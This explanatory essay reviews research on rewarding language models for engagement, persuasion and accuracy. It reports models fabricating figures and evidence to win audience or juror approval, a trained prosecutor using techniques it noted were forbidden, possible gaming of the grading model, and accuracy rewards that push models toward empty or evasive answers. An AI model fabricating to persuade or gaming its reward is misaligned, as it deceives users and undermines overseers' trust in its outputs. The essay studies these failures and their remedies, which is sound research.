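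One of the news articles reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people. The untrained model's post gave no death toll. The post written after rejection fine-tuning correctly said that at least 78 people had died, but the one written after text feedback said 80. That number is a fabrication because the article doesn't support it, even though "at least 78" doesn't rule it out.

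A toll of 80 is hardly more sensational than one of 78. The example suggests a more ordinary explanation for Qwen's rise. Training may have made posts more specific, and each extra figure was another chance to make a mistake. El and Zou counted posts with an unsupported figure, not the share of figures that were unsupported, so their results can't confirm or rule this out.

For the other two tasks, the abstract pairs results from different training methods or models. The 6.3% gain in sales is from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in deception is from Llama with text feedback. In elections, the 4.9% gain is Llama's, while the rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism are Qwen's. El and Zou kept these pairings in the abstract on the website of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. The pattern remains when the numbers are matched correctly. Llama's 4.9-point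 gain in elections came with 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populism.

### Whether popularity cost accuracy

Some of El and Zou's results don't fit the term "trade-off", which they use to describe their finding and which the deeplearning.ai article *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* repeats. A trade-off would mean that a model could become more popular only by giving something up.

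Llama became more popular on social media under both training methods while its disinformation fell. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% with rejection fine-tuning, or about five extra pitches in 1,024. If the pitches are independent, chance alone would produce a difference of that size about a quarter of the time. Qwen's sales performance barely improved, with the model winning only 50.1% of its comparisons.

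Even Qwen's large gain on social media came mostly from posts that GPT-4o didn't flag. Suppose that all the flagged posts, 4.79% of the total, won their comparisons. The other posts must then have won

(57.51 − 4.79) / 95.21 = 55.4%

of theirs. Qwen could therefore have replaced every flagged post with an ordinary one and kept most of its advantage. The fabrications came with the popularity but explain little of it.

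Averages can also make the increase look more general than it was. Disinformation on social media rose by an average of 71% across the four trained models. (The main results give 47% because they also count the two untrained models as zeros.) But averaging percentage increases gives great weight to Qwen, because it started from a very low rate. The average rate for the two models trained with text feedback rose from 4.72% to 5.16%, an increase of only 9%.

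El and Zou also report strong positive correlations between popularity and bad behaviour in eight of ten cases. Each case covers one model and one behaviour, so it has at most three data points, one from the untrained model and two from its trained versions. If both trained versions became more popular and behaved worse, a strong correlation is almost guaranteed.

### A second audience

El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the country. Every trained model again beat its untrained version. Misrepresentation and populism rose in every case, as they had with the first audience. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Across the two audiences, all eight models trained for social media became more popular, and disinformation fell in five of them.

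The rise in populism is the most reliable of these increases, because it appeared in all eight comparisons and involved hundreds of speeches rather than a few dozen. In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while the trained ones wrote of the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. Similarly, when Wang and Sudhir trained a model on Upworthy's clicks, the word "shocking" became more common in its headlines. Both results concern charged language, though, and a speech can be populist without containing a false statement.

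The repeat also happens to show how much the results vary by chance. An untrained model hasn't learned from either audience, so its rate of disinformation should be the same in both experiments. But Qwen's was 1.66% in the first and 2.70% in the second, and Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%, most likely because each model wrote a new set of posts. Llama's fall of 2.25 points after text feedback is barely larger than the 1.92-point gap between its two starting rates, so it is weak evidence that training made Llama more accurate. Qwen's rise is more convincing, because its rate with text feedback was 4.79% in both experiments, well above either starting rate.

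El and Zou give a standard deviation of only 2.1 percentage points for the 188.6% rise. They calculated it by having GPT-4o grade the messages three times, so it reflects the grader's consistency but not the chance variation in which posts Qwen wrote. A rough 95% interval for that variation runs from a rise of about 70% to one of about 400%. A commenter on Language Log had a point in objecting to the "spurious precision" of the figures.

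### The change in odds

The odds formula from preference training gives another way to compare the two models. If every false post earns *d* more reward than every true one, training multiplies the odds of a false post by exp(d/β), where β is again the penalty strength. Counting a post as false if GPT-4o flagged it for disinformation, the results with text feedback and the first audience are:

| | Odds before | Odds after | Ratio | Implied reward advantage of false posts |
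|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.017 | 0.050 | 2.98 | about 1.1β |
| Llama | 0.084 | 0.059 | 0.69 | about −0.4β |

Qwen's odds of disinformation roughly tripled, while Llama's fell by about 30%. The strength of the audience preference implied by an advantage of 1.1β depends on β. Under the usual reward model formula, false posts would win 75% of comparisons with true ones if β is 1, but only 53% if β is 0.1.

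This is only an illustration, because El and Zou's training had neither a reward score nor a β. It selected the better of two messages, which limits how far the audience's taste can shift the training examples. If a share *p* of posts is false, the chance that at least one of two is false is

1 − (1 − p)^2

which is about 2p when p is small. An audience that chose the false post every time would therefore raise the share of false posts among the winners from 1.66% to only 3.29%. Qwen went further, to 3.97% with rejection fine-tuning and 4.79% with text feedback.

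Chance could explain the excess, especially if Qwen's true starting rate was closer to the 2.70% in the second experiment. Fine-tuning may also have led to errors that weren't in the audience's favourite posts. For example, Qwen could have learned from accurate winning posts to include more figures, then got some of them wrong when it wrote about new articles.

A model fine-tuned on a randomly chosen message from each pair would have been a useful control. The karma experiment also lacked a control of this kind.

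### An audience that could not check

The first audience was 20 film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who lives in Kansas and loves her dog, Toto, and a bitter Shakespearean actor from the science fiction comedy *Galaxy Quest*. GPT-4o mini played every character from a short biography, so their responses all drew on the same information and probably reflected many of the same preferences.

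The characters saw the two messages but not the source text. Dorothy didn't know that the article about Quetta gave a toll of at least 78, so she could not have preferred 80 because it was false. She could only reward features that false posts might share, such as detail or confidence. Wen and colleagues' reward models also scored arguments about a passage without receiving it.

Like the simulated users, many real users don't read the article, but some know the subject and others see corrections in the replies. El and Zou acknowledge that real users "can draw on external knowledge and penalize fabricated information", which might reduce the problem. They also argue that artificial audiences may become realistic if people let AI assistants shop for them. But such an assistant could have access to the product's specifications, and the simulated customers saw only the pitches.

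### What counted as disinformation

GPT-4o flagged a message for disinformation if it introduced a number or other quantitative claim that was not in the source. One of the articles was about Roger Federer and the French Open. A post that added the correct number of titles he had won would have counted as disinformation, but one that invented a quotation from him without a number would not. "Fabrication" is a better term for what GPT-4o was looking for, because "disinformation" usually implies an intention to deceive, which the test did not measure.

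For sales, GPT-4o had to say whether a pitch recommended, justified or minimised unfair or deceptive conduct, which is a less direct check than whether it described the product correctly. In El and Zou's example, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. That pitch may be deceptive even though it doesn't recommend deception.

El and Zou checked GPT-4o's verdicts by hand on 20 messages per question, ten positive and ten negative. Their judgments matched its verdicts on 18 of the 20 for every question except unsafe encouragement, where they matched on 16. That agreement is reasonable, but the sample is too small to show how reliable GPT-4o is with rare behaviour. For disinformation on social media, it wrongly flagged one of the ten clean posts. At that rate, it would have flagged at least about 10% of all posts, but the highest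 rate for any model was 7.78%, so the real false-alarm rate must be lower. Still, even a 1% false-alarm rate would account for more than half of Qwen's starting rate.

A constant rate of false alarms could not produce an increase. But if the trained models put more figures in their posts, GPT-4o would have had more figures to misjudge.

### The test with real people

El and Zou tested one trained model on people, using sales pitches for 49 products. They recruited 40 participants and kept the 38 who passed the attention checks. For about half of the products, each participant read one pitch from the untrained model and one from the trained model, then chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%, compared with 55.9% in the simulation.

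The close match is good evidence that the simulated customers and real people preferred similar sales pitches. The evidence is a little weaker than the reported p-value of 0.00016 implies, because that calculation treats all 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people and 49 pairs of pitches.

The test provides almost no evidence about whether people reward deception. With text feedback, GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of Llama's pitches for misrepresentation, so a sample of 49 would contain one or two flagged pitches. El and Zou also ran no human test for elections or social media, where they found the disinformation.

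### Follow-ups in 2026

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied a similar conflict without training the models. Ten models chose memes to post in a simulated market that rewarded them with karma. When the researchers told the models they had to reach a target to survive, all ten chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 15 percentage points. Harmful memes included slurs, advocacy of violence and fabricated claims about public figures.

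The models were not told how the market worked, but many apparently expected offensive content to be rewarded. This suggests that a model can favour such content before anyone trains it on an audience's reactions. But choosing offensive content did not reliably help. Returns fell under pressure for six of the ten models, and in competitive tournaments the more ethical agents finished higher overall. Sakib and colleagues set the rewards themselves, usually giving harmful memes the highest base karma in sympathetic communities but removing 30% of them. The result therefore cannot show what real audiences reward.

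Bidding agents in *Evolving Deception* (2026) likewise deceived more when they were explicitly allowed to, but they did not win more often. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports strategic deception by bargaining agents and warns of the risk when developers train agents to maximise financial gain.

*CHASE* (2026) comes closer to El and Zou's race to the bottom. In its simulation, creators rewrote their content over 20 rounds to get a higher ranking from a language model. The features that the ranker rewarded gradually became a poorer guide to quality as rated by independent judges, although the effects varied greatly across the six subject areas. The study also controlled for the effects of rewriting in general, which El and Zou's experiment did not.

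None of these studies repeated El and Zou's training. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They also trained Qwen3-8B with a simulated audience, but rewarded changes in belief instead of likes, and found more than four times as many fabrications.

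## Rewards for persuasion and for accuracy, 2025 and 2026

An engaging answer holds a reader's attention, and a persuasive one changes what they believe. The two qualities often go together, because an answer can't change the mind of someone who has stopped reading it. But a ghost story set in a post office may hold a reader's attention without affecting their views on postal reform, while a dull table of delivery times may change those views at a glance.

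A developer who rewards persuasion has to choose a conclusion, and an answer scores only if it moves people toward that conclusion. An answer that agrees with what people already think scores low, though it often gets a like or a thumbs-up. Both persuasion scores and likes can reward false claims, because people who can't check a claim respond to it the same way whether it is true or invented.

### Persuading people about politics

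*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Each model tried to persuade the participant of an assigned position on one of 707 issues, in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants kept 36 to 42% of the original change in agreement.

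A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations. On a subset, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims counted as accurate, but changes that made a model more persuasive usually made it less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
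| A reward model picks the most persuasive reply (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| The model imitates highly persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 points, not significant | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 replaces GPT-4o from August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

The first row is the most direct test of a reward for persuasion. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, then had it choose from at least 12 candidates at each turn. As in Chai's app, the underlying model stayed the same, so the effect was limited to what the candidates contained. The larger drop in the last row is harder to interpret, because OpenAI has not disclosed everything it changed between the two versions, and there is no evidence that it trained the later one to persuade.

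Instructions also had a large effect. The most persuasive of the eight was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which changed opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain request to be as persuasive as possible. With this instruction, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, but 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

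### Whether the false claims did the persuading

These results have two possible explanations. False claims may persuade better than true ones, or persuasion may depend on the number of claims, with accuracy falling as a model runs out of facts it can state reliably. Hackenburg and colleagues found more support for the second. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, a higher number of inaccurate claims was not associated with greater persuasion. Telling one Llama model to use fabricated information also did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

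The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. Each conversation with such a system would therefore contain about three times as many accurate claims as the average (15.5 instead of 4.7) and about seven times as many inaccurate ones (6.6 instead of 0.9).

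If this explanation is right, rewarding persuasion can lower accuracy even when the audience doesn't prefer false claims, because people respond to the amount of apparent evidence, and some of it is false. Outside an experiment, however, few people may want a political discussion packed with facts. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were paid volunteers, though they could have stopped after two turns but stayed for seven on average. A developer who also rewarded holding users' attention might get a model that made fewer claims, and possibly fewer mistakes.

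### A prosecutor rewarded for changing a juror's mind

Choosing among a dozen replies puts much less pressure on a model than reinforcement learning does. Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a setting where they could reliably identify fabrications. They used 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence.

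One model played the prosecutor and saw the whole list. Another, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror and saw only what the prosecutor presented. Over three rounds the prosecutor argued for conviction, and after each the juror gave a probability that the defendant was guilty. The reward was

reward = final belief in guilt − starting belief in guilt + a small bonus for correct formatting

A neutral juror started at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. The researchers trained prosecutors based on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for 100 steps on 1,121 cases and tested them on the other 100 cases.

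Training greatly increased the change in belief that it rewarded. With the stubborn juror, the average change rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger, out of a possible 0.90. But fabricated claims also rose, from about one per game to more than six, even though the prosecutor's basic instructions included "be honest about what you present".

In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor told the juror about "a public-house surveillance video", although none of these trials took place after 1913. It also invented a handwritten note and claimed, without support from the evidence, that only one defendant could enter the room where the bag was hidden.

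Fabrication was most common after training against the stubborn juror, when the prosecutor fabricated something in nearly all games, compared with 73% after training against a neutral juror. Probability theory suggests that this is because the stubborn juror needs much stronger evidence. A rational juror multiplies the odds of guilt by the strength of the evidence. To end at 0.96, or odds of 24 to 1, a neutral juror who starts at even odds needs evidence that multiplies them by 24, while a stubborn juror who starts at 1 to 9 needs evidence that multiplies them by 216. The case file contains the same evidence for both, so it falls further short with the stubborn juror. The prosecutor also has more reward to gain, because a stubborn juror's belief can rise by up to 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a neutral juror.

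The models also fabricated more than before in situations they had not trained on, when they played a seller inviting buyers to view a house or a nutritionist advising a patient.

### Why fabrication paid

The set-up made fabrication almost risk-free. Wei and colleagues told the juror that the prosecutor might withhold evidence, but that whatever it revealed "is always true". El and Zou's simulated customers couldn't check a sales pitch, but this juror was told not to doubt the evidence at all. Real jurors hear from the defence, and many would question a surveillance video from before 1914. The experiment therefore shows how a model behaves when lies go unpunished, and probably overstates how much it would fabricate for a more sceptical audience.

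Honest arguments also earned reward. The researchers classed 31 persuasive techniques as legitimate and 11 as *misaligned*, meaning that they distorted the facts or put improper pressure on the juror. They then looked at which techniques went with a larger change in belief across 8,800 games, adjusting for the case, the model and the type of instructions. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and telling the juror what to believe had some of the strongest associations. So did logical argument, which counted as legitimate, and anchoring, which means setting an early reference point for later judgements.

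A prosecutor could thus have become more persuasive by arguing better, but the reward did not favor this over inventing a witness. Inventing one may be easier to learn than building a stronger argument from the available evidence.

Some of the fabrications may not have been deliberate lies. Wei and colleagues collected invented claims from three stages of training and asked models from each stage whether the claims were true. The fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, but the later models were worse at recognising them. Models also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked the question on its own.

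The researchers concluded that some fabrications are hallucinations, in which the model does not detect that it lacks support for the claim. The mid-trial answers are ambiguous, because a model trained to win may keep vouching for its evidence even after the judge asks it to be truthful. Its answers to the separate questions are more convincing, because it had no juror to persuade.

### Remedies for the prosecutor

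Before rewarding the prosecutor, Wei and colleagues tried to teach it better habits. They gave it definitions of all 42 techniques and told it which ones not to use. They also fine-tuned some versions on 614 games in which no misaligned technique appeared. These came either from the same model or from the stronger GPT-5.4 mini.

| Preparation | Change in misaligned techniques per game, Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
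|---|---|---|
| Instructions | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Instructions and its own clean games | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Instructions and GPT-5.4 mini's clean games | −45.1% | −16.4% |

These benefits faded once the researchers began to reward persuasion, although models that had learned from GPT-5.4 mini stayed somewhat better. Further training favours whatever earns reward, even when the instructions forbid it. The prosecutor sometimes noted in its written reasoning which techniques were forbidden, then used them anyway.

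The second remedy changed the reward itself. It subtracted 0.3 for each kind of misaligned technique that appeared in a game:

reward = change in belief + formatting bonus − 0.3 × number of kinds of misaligned technique

With instructions and this penalty, the use of misaligned techniques fell by 56.7% for the smaller model and 55.3% for the larger after 200 steps. But the change in the juror's belief grew by only 27.3% and 26.0%, compared with 76% and 132% with simpler instructions and no penalty.

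Adding GPT-5.4 mini's clean games gave the best results. Misaligned techniques fell by 72.1% and 60.5%, and the change in belief grew by 31.0% and 48.5%. The models seem to have learned honest ways to persuade from these examples that they had not discovered on their own. The models' own clean games added little once training with the penalty began, presumably because the models already did everything in them. With the combined remedy, these small models balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5.

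Most of the improvement came from a drop in coercion, such as telling the juror what probability to assign. Factual distortion was harder to remove. This may be partly because the penalty applied once to each kind of technique, however often the prosecutor used it. A prosecutor lost 0.3 for inventing witnesses, whether it invented one or six. If the lies together raised the juror's belief by more than 0.3, they still increased the prosecutor's net reward. It may also be easier to stop giving the juror orders than to replace missing evidence.

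The third remedy trained the prosecutor to recognise fabrications while still rewarding it for persuasion. It learned to recognise them almost perfectly, but used about as many misaligned techniques as before. So although some fabrications may have begun as mistakes, an inability to recognise them does not explain why they continued.

The same Qwen model played the juror, labelled the prosecutor's techniques and supplied the penalty, so some of the measured improvement could come from prosecutors learning to get around its judgements. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts in 30 games. None of those games came from a model trained only on persuasion, where fabrication rose, though the fabrications there were also easier to spot. The remedies followed a similar pattern with a different model as the juror, so they are less likely to have depended on one juror's quirks.

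### Why a reward for accuracy alone can produce empty answers

Penalizing false claims doesn't specify what the model should write instead, and it can favor answers with fewer claims. Suppose each claim a model makes has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, and an answer earns a reward of 1 if every claim is true and 0 otherwise. An answer with a single claim earns the reward 90% of the time, compared with 35% for ten claims and 12% for 20. An answer of "I don't know" contains no claims, so it always earns the reward.

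A reward for the *share* of true claims has a similar problem. A model usually has higher confidence in some claims than in others, so it can raise the share by dropping all but the safest. An answer that said only "Goldfish are fish" would be fully accurate but tell the reader very little.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tested an all-or-nothing reward on Qwen3 models. A checking model compared each answer with web pages and gave 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 if it found any. In biographies written by the 8-billion-parameter model, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Incorrect claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5. On short factual questions, the model learned to say it did not know. In one test, it declined to answer 55% of the questions, and its accuracy on the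 rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

The model kept its correct claims because the researchers also penalised it for moving away from its starting point. When the penalty was too weak, it began to write very short, uninformative answers. In the idealised formula for preference training, an all-or-nothing reward removes the answers that fail and leaves the rest in their original proportions, so detailed true answers survive. But a real model can't reliably predict which of its claims will pass on a new question, so if the penalty is weak, the easiest way to avoid failing is to write less.

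A graded reward, based on the share of claims that were supported, lowered answer quality more than an all-or-nothing reward did. On a test in which a language model judges general answer quality, the original model scored 54.7, the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward scored 53.9, and the model trained with the graded reward scored 42.2. The graded-reward model had learned to write vague, obviously true statements and to add correct facts that had little to do with the question.

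Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried the opposite, rewarding answers for general quality as judged by a language model. The share of false claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4% for the larger model and from 66.2% to 68.1% for the smaller. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. The increases are small and the judge was not a person, but the results resemble human ratings, in which errors lower an answer's score less than they should.

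### Asking for accuracy and substance together

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that researchers at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, designed to prevent both false and empty answers. Early versions of their model earned a reward for accuracy and detail without properly answering the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

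For an answer with T checkable claims, of which F have support from a web search, their reward is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, 0 if not)

The first term rewards accuracy, the second detail, and the third relevance and general quality. The 1 added to the denominator lowers the score of very short answers. A single true claim earns 1/2 on the first term, while 29 true claims out of 40 earn 0.71. But nine true claims with no mistakes earn 0.9, so the first term still favours cautious answers over broad ones.

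The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations and averaged the results over six sets of questions. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of the original model.

| Rewarded qualities | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
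| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, ten times the weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

When the researchers rewarded accuracy alone, the average number of claims per answer fell from about 46 to 40, but the number of supported claims rose. GPT-4o still usually preferred the original answers, apparently because some of the supported facts were irrelevant. Adding a reward for detail made this worse. The most useful combination was accuracy and relevance. It raised the share of supported claims by 23 percentage points and their number by 23%, and GPT-4o slightly preferred the new answers.

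The last row shows how sensitive such a reward is to its weights. In that row λ and μ are both 0.1, so each doubling of the number of supported claims adds about 0.07, and winning the judge's approval adds 0.1. Two doublings therefore add about 0.14, which is more than the model gets for answering the question well. If λ were 0.01, two doublings would add about 0.014.

These gains show that accuracy and substance need not conflict, at least for a small model with much room to improve. But all the evidence comes from automatic graders, because paying people to check long answers was too expensive. The researchers used different graders for training and the final test, which reduces the risk that the model learned only to score well with one grader.

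### Letting the user choose the balance

The right balance also depends on the use. Someone checking a drug dose may want only what is certain, while someone writing a quiz may accept a few doubtful details and check them later. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained a model to write biographies in which at least a requested share of the facts would be correct. They prepared the training examples as follows:

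1. The model wrote a biography without restrictions.
2. GPT-4 split it into separate facts.
3. The model estimated how likely each fact was to be true.
4. The researchers removed the least certain facts until the rest met the target.
5. GPT-4 joined the remaining facts into a new biography.

Fine-tuning on these examples taught the model to drop its weakest claims first. The table shows how often its biographies met each target.

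| Requested share of correct facts | No request | Request without training | Request after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.6% |

Training helped, but simply asking for more certainty did not. At similar accuracy, the trained model usually included somewhat more facts than the untrained one. It still missed each target more than three quarters of the time. It met the strictest target more often than the two easier ones, probably because a request for complete certainty made it write much less. Gong and colleagues tested only one 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, and only on biographies, so a stronger model might do much better.

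### Adding interest to the score, or making it conditional

A developer who wants answers to be both interesting and true could add a score for interest to a score for accuracy. FAIR's reward and the prosecutor's penalty work this way. Alternatively, the developer could reward an answer for being interesting only if its claims pass a check.

Suppose a user asks about goldfish memory and the model has three possible answers. The first simply states that goldfish remember things for months. The second tells the true story of the goldfish that learned to drive. The third tells the same story in five claims, including a made-up one about a fish overtaking a cyclist. The scores for interest are invented.

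| Answer | Share of claims true | Interest | Sum of both | Sum with half weight on interest | Interest counts only if every claim passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and true | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Vivid and true | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.35 | 1.7 |
| Vivid, one claim invented | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The simple sum gives the highest score to the answer with the invented cyclist. Halving the weight on interest puts the true story narrowly ahead. But if a question had no vivid true answer, the invented one would still beat the dull true one unless the weight on interest was below 0.25. No single weight suits every question, because the right weight depends on how interesting the available true answers are. The conditional rule ranks both true answers above the invented one in either case, and still ranks the vivid true answer above the dull one.

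The rule relies on a check instead of a rater's sense of what is plausible. If the check is reliable, the claim about a secret moon base that persuaded a credulous judge would get no credit for being interesting.

The rule depends on the accuracy of the check. If the check misses the invented cyclist with probability m, that answer scores 2.0 when the check misses the invention and 0.8 when it catches it, an average of 0.8 + 1.2m. This average is higher than the plain true answer's score when m is above 33%, and higher than the vivid true answer's when m is above 75%. Training also makes m harder to control, because the model may learn which kinds of invention the check usually misses.

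The strictness of the check matters too. If an answer needed only 80% of its claims to be true, the cyclist would pass and win again. If every claim must be true and each has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with 20 claims passes only 36% of the time, which gives the model some incentive to write less. The reward for interest counteracts this incentive only if longer answers are more interesting.

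### A test of the conditional rule

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, compared both approaches on a different pair of goals, rewarding a 7-billion-parameter model for solving mathematics problems correctly and for keeping its answers under 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short was much easier, and the model learned to do that first, sacrificing correctness.

Reducing the weight on length to three quarters or a half hardly changed this. A conditional rule, which rewarded a short answer only if it was also correct, worked better. On a set of difficult competition problems, the model solved 53.1% with the ordinary sum and 57.7% with the conditional rule. The share of answers that were too long was 85.6% before training, 0.2% with the ordinary sum and 12.3% with the conditional rule. Changing the weight on length also had a more predictable effect with the conditional rule.

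The same study identified a flaw in how GRPO, a common training method, combines rewards. GRPO compares several answers to the same question by subtracting the average reward from each answer's reward and dividing by the spread. Suppose one of two answers is neither interesting nor accurate and scores 0. If the other is both, and scores 2, the adjusted rewards are −0.71 and 0.71. If the other has only one of these qualities, and scores 1, the adjusted rewards are the same, so the model gets no extra reward for achieving both. Liu, Dong and colleagues adjust each reward separately before adding them, which gives the answer with both qualities 1.41 instead of 0.71.

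Interest may be an easy goal, as length was, because a model can raise its score by choosing more striking words, whereas getting more facts right requires knowledge. This is a reason to expect a conditional rule to help. But a check on open-ended claims will miss some errors and reject some true claims, while a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem almost perfectly.

### Interest and accuracy in the same run

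No published study appears to have rewarded a language model for both rated interest and checked accuracy in the same training run. Several studies come close by combining a check on facts with a measure of general preference. FAIR's third term is one example. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a preference reward model and a length penalty to its factual reward, and *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) pairs a model that judges correctness with one that judges preference. Preference is a poor substitute for interest because it also reflects agreement, confidence and length.

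The nearest precedent, *Attractive or Faithful?* (2020), used popularity to train a system to write headlines and also assessed whether the headlines matched their articles. It reports more attractive headlines than earlier systems produced, with no loss of faithfulness. However, checking a headline against a single article is much easier than checking an answer that could be about anything.

If such an experiment simply asked raters how interesting an answer is, their doubts about its truth would lower the score, and the accuracy check would then count the same problem again. Altay and colleagues' "if true" question avoids this, but it would give some of the most outlandish made-up claims the highest scores. A developer who used it without a reliable accuracy check could therefore end up with a less accurate model than ordinary ratings would produce.
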